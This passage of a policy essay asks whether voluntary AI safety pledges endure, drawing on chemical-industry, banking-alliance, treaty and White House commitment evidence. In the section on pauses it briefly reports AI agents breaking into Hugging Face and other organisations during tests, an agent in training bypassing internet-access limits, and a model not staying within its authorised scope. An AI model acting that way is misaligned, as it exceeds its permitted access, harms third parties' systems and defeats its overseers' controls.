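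The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, but only non-members' reductions sped up after 1990. Without that comparison, an observer might have credited the pledge for the members' large improvement. One explanation King and Lenox suggest for the difference is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to impose them, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

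The chemical industry made third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Auditors may have checked for the required management systems, which a company could have without polluting less. An audit of an AI safety framework could have the same weakness if the auditor confirms that the company followed its procedures but not that its models are safe.

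### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 under a UN programme and promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that it had nearly 150 members at its peak. The alliance weakened in several ways before it closed after four years.

Members began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance openly in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) notes that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. The alliance then tried to keep the remaining members by requiring less of them. It removed a requirement that had applied to all members, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need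 to fill gap* (2025). Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the alliance's April 2025 guidance also allowed more flexibility.

Neither change kept the alliance going. In August it paused its work and asked members to vote on whether it should stop being a membership organisation and become a source of guidance. Its steering group called this the most appropriate model in a statement published by UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme behind the alliance. On 3 October the alliance announced that members had agreed and that it would stop operating immediately.

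A similar alliance of asset managers survived but weakened its pledge. It suspended its activities in January 2025 and announced in October that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Judging pledges only by whether the alliance survives would count this one as a success.

Leaving an alliance doesn't always mean dropping the promise. In March 2025, Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported that Wells Fargo had abandoned its climate goals but the other five major American banks still had theirs. Likewise, a company could ask the British government to remove its name from the Seoul list and still follow a strict framework, or stay on the list with a framework that no longer limits anything.

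The wider record in 2025 was also better than the banks' departures suggest. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* describes rollbacks as the exception among countries, regions and companies. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of more than 4,000 companies that report to CDP, in which 84% had kept or raised their commitments and 16% had scaled back. But a company can keep a target without meeting it, and a count of companies that still report can easily miss those that have stopped.

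Government pressure usually helps to keep a pledge alive, but in the banks' case politicians threatened companies for belonging to the group. In this respect the case is the most relevant to AI, because American officials could also accuse AI developers of restricting competition if they agreed with one another to delay their models. A company that makes and keeps its own promise runs much less of that risk, but it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

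### Whether a treaty would do better

Lack of binding force may not fully explain why pledges decay, because treaties are binding and their measured results have also been disappointing. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) pooled the existing quantitative studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact.

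Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments got diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences afterwards. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with climate targets.

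Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, was the only treaty design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The studies also found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or came into force, which suggests that negotiating and publicly agreeing to a text may matter more than its legal status.

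A treaty with "no measurable effect" may still have changed how countries behaved. Countries choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to know what they would have done otherwise, and researchers have barely studied some treaties. A treaty can also succeed even when the average across treaties shows no effect. Many researchers credit the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, with ending most production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that stay out, which fits the finding about enforcement.

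The results are still a reason not to assume that the Seoul commitments would work if they were a treaty, since a binding text with no penalties might decay similarly. The results also give reason to doubt that transparency is enough, though American laws on frontier AI rely heavily on it. However, companies are easier to punish than states, because a regulator can fine a company that hides a test result, while few international bodies can fine a government.

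### How companies have kept the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "report limitations" or "insider threat detection program". A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the wording required, and zero otherwise.

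Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. The phrase "protect children", for instance, doesn't specify exactly what a company must do. The researchers credited Meta for its work with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

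The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), and Apple (13%). The differences between promises are more informative than the differences between companies.

| White House promise | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got the points automatically |
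| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the government |
| Attack models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
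| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for the promise to secure model weights. The averages differ only because Palantir, a data analysis company, has full marks in their detailed table and zero in their summary. By either average, this promise had the least public evidence behind it.

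A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and apart from the promise to report on models, the companies hadn't agreed to publish anything. They also have good reasons to keep security details from thieves. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did.

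The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices fitted the promises better from the start, so the White House commitments may have recorded what companies were already doing, as the Seoul text did for companies that already had frameworks. Because the scores describe a single moment, they can reveal quiet non-performance at most, not whether companies were getting better or worse.

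### Weaker promises and real pauses

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has an outside panel grade the leading developers. Reviewers for its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

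The grades are expert opinions, and the institute openly wants companies to slow down. The finding about pauses is easier to check because it concerns published documents, and for Anthropic it is clearly right. It is less clear for OpenAI, whose clause on rivals allows weaker safeguards only under conditions that the company has not publicly claimed to have met. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes the companies as having "quietly backed away", but Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their promises openly, in published rules.

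The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also describes how the same four developers gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Military customers pay well, and a company that turns them down leaves the work to its competitors, so keeping those bans put a developer at a disadvantage, much as a unilateral pause does.

Within days of the index, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. This gave OpenAI a reason to pause work. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, where that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI also stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned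 training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

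OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a much broader pause that also covered other training, testing and tool use with the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

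The incidents explain most of these decisions better than the pledges do. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so that promise can't have made it stop. OpenAI's pauses followed specific containment failures, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company would change its rules afterwards, which suggests the old ones had not handled the problem well. Once their software had broken into other people's computers, both companies also had ordinary reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and investigations.

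OpenAI's pause on 7 August is the best evidence that a pledge mattered. That day, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for critical models even during development, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked them. In September it confirmed the critical rating for hacking and released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. A company that took its own threshold seriously would do roughly the same. But the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month before the pause, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have stopped without it.

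Pledges may also have helped indirectly. A company that has promised to test for dangerous abilities needs staff and tools to do so, and these make it easier to notice trouble and decide what to stop. Clearer evidence that pledges work would be a company pausing because a model crossed a published threshold, before anything had gone wrong.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work without waiting for every rival to join them. This weakens Anthropic's earlier argument that stopping alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But pausing for a few weeks to fix a known fault is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt in Anthropic's old policy, so the pauses don't show that either company would accept such a halt.

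### What separates hardening from decay

Precise pledges can still lapse, since almost a third of the climate targets disappeared even though each had a number and a date. But precision makes it easier to see when a pledge is weakening and easier to write the pledge into law. That may be one reason California's legislators copied the promise to publish a framework but not the one to help with the world's greatest challenges.

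Monitoring has a fairly weak record. Certification had no visible effect on chemical emissions, and oversight had none on most treaties. Jiang and colleagues found that more targets disappeared in countries where environmental disclosure was compulsory, possibly because companies there found it easier to drop a target than to report a failure. But fewer disappeared where the press was freer. Monitoring seems to help when someone outside the company learns the result and can act on it.

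Crises often lead to promises. Nash found that American trade associations issued codes of practice in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, and Chernobyl led to a treaty within months. Yet the members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than other companies. King and Lenox point out that the industry was protecting its reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion without changing what its factories emitted. The AI incidents of 2026 likewise led to pauses and the White House Accord, neither of which guarantees different behaviour once attention moves on.

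Pledges have held up best when a regulator was ready to act. The nuclear operators had such a regulator behind them, and enforcement distinguished the more effective treaties. King later reached a similar view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which says successful programmes have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules. In the case of the banking alliance, by contrast, the officials most ready to act were hostile to it.

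Competition most weakens promises that cost a company more when its rivals don't make them. A bank that refuses to finance an oil field may lose the business to another bank. Publishing a safety framework costs a company little by comparison, even if no competitor publishes one. The nuclear operators faced less of this pressure because regulated electricity prices meant they hardly competed with one another.

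These cases can't establish how much each condition matters, because there are only a few of them and the conditions tend to occur together. The nuclear operators, for example, had both a strong regulator and little competition. Still, the cases support a modest forecast for each promise in the Seoul text.

| Seoul promise | What helps it | What works against it | Likeliest course |
|---|---|---|---|
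| Publish a safety framework | It is cheap, easy to check and required by law in California | The laws don't reach every signatory | Hardening for large developers, quiet non-performance by some others |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | The EU Code requires measurable tiers | Companies write and amend their own | Dilution by rewriting |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Companies want to keep them from thieves anyway | The best protection is expensive, and outsiders can't see it | Partial performance that nobody can verify |
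| Report capabilities and limitations | Capabilities are good advertising, and new laws require reports | Limitations are bad advertising | Hardening, with fuller reports on capabilities than on limits |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Audits have support in Congress | The words "if at all" allow a company to use none | Hardening if Congress acts, otherwise vague statements |
| Don't develop or deploy a model above the thresholds | The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal | It is costly if rivals carry on, and companies judge their own models | Dilution in the United States, better prospects in the EU |
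| Help with the world's greatest challenges | Companies like to publicise such work | Nobody can say what would count as failure | It stays in the text and people forget it |

The forecast for thresholds is the easiest to test. When a model gets close to a threshold, a company can add safeguards, hold the model back or move the threshold. Moving it may be justified if new research shows that the old one measured the wrong thing. But if several companies raise their thresholds shortly before releasing models that would have crossed the old ones, and justify the change more by citing competitors than research, the promise is weakening even though every framework is still published.

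The promise not to develop or deploy is unlikely to last while each company has to keep it without its rivals doing the same. It would be more likely to last if the same limit applied to a company's main rivals and a public body could enforce it, because the company would then lose less by stopping and more by carrying on. A serious accident could persuade legislators to create such a limit, and the benefit would be more lasting if they already had a workable draft, as governments did when they met in Vienna after Chernobyl.
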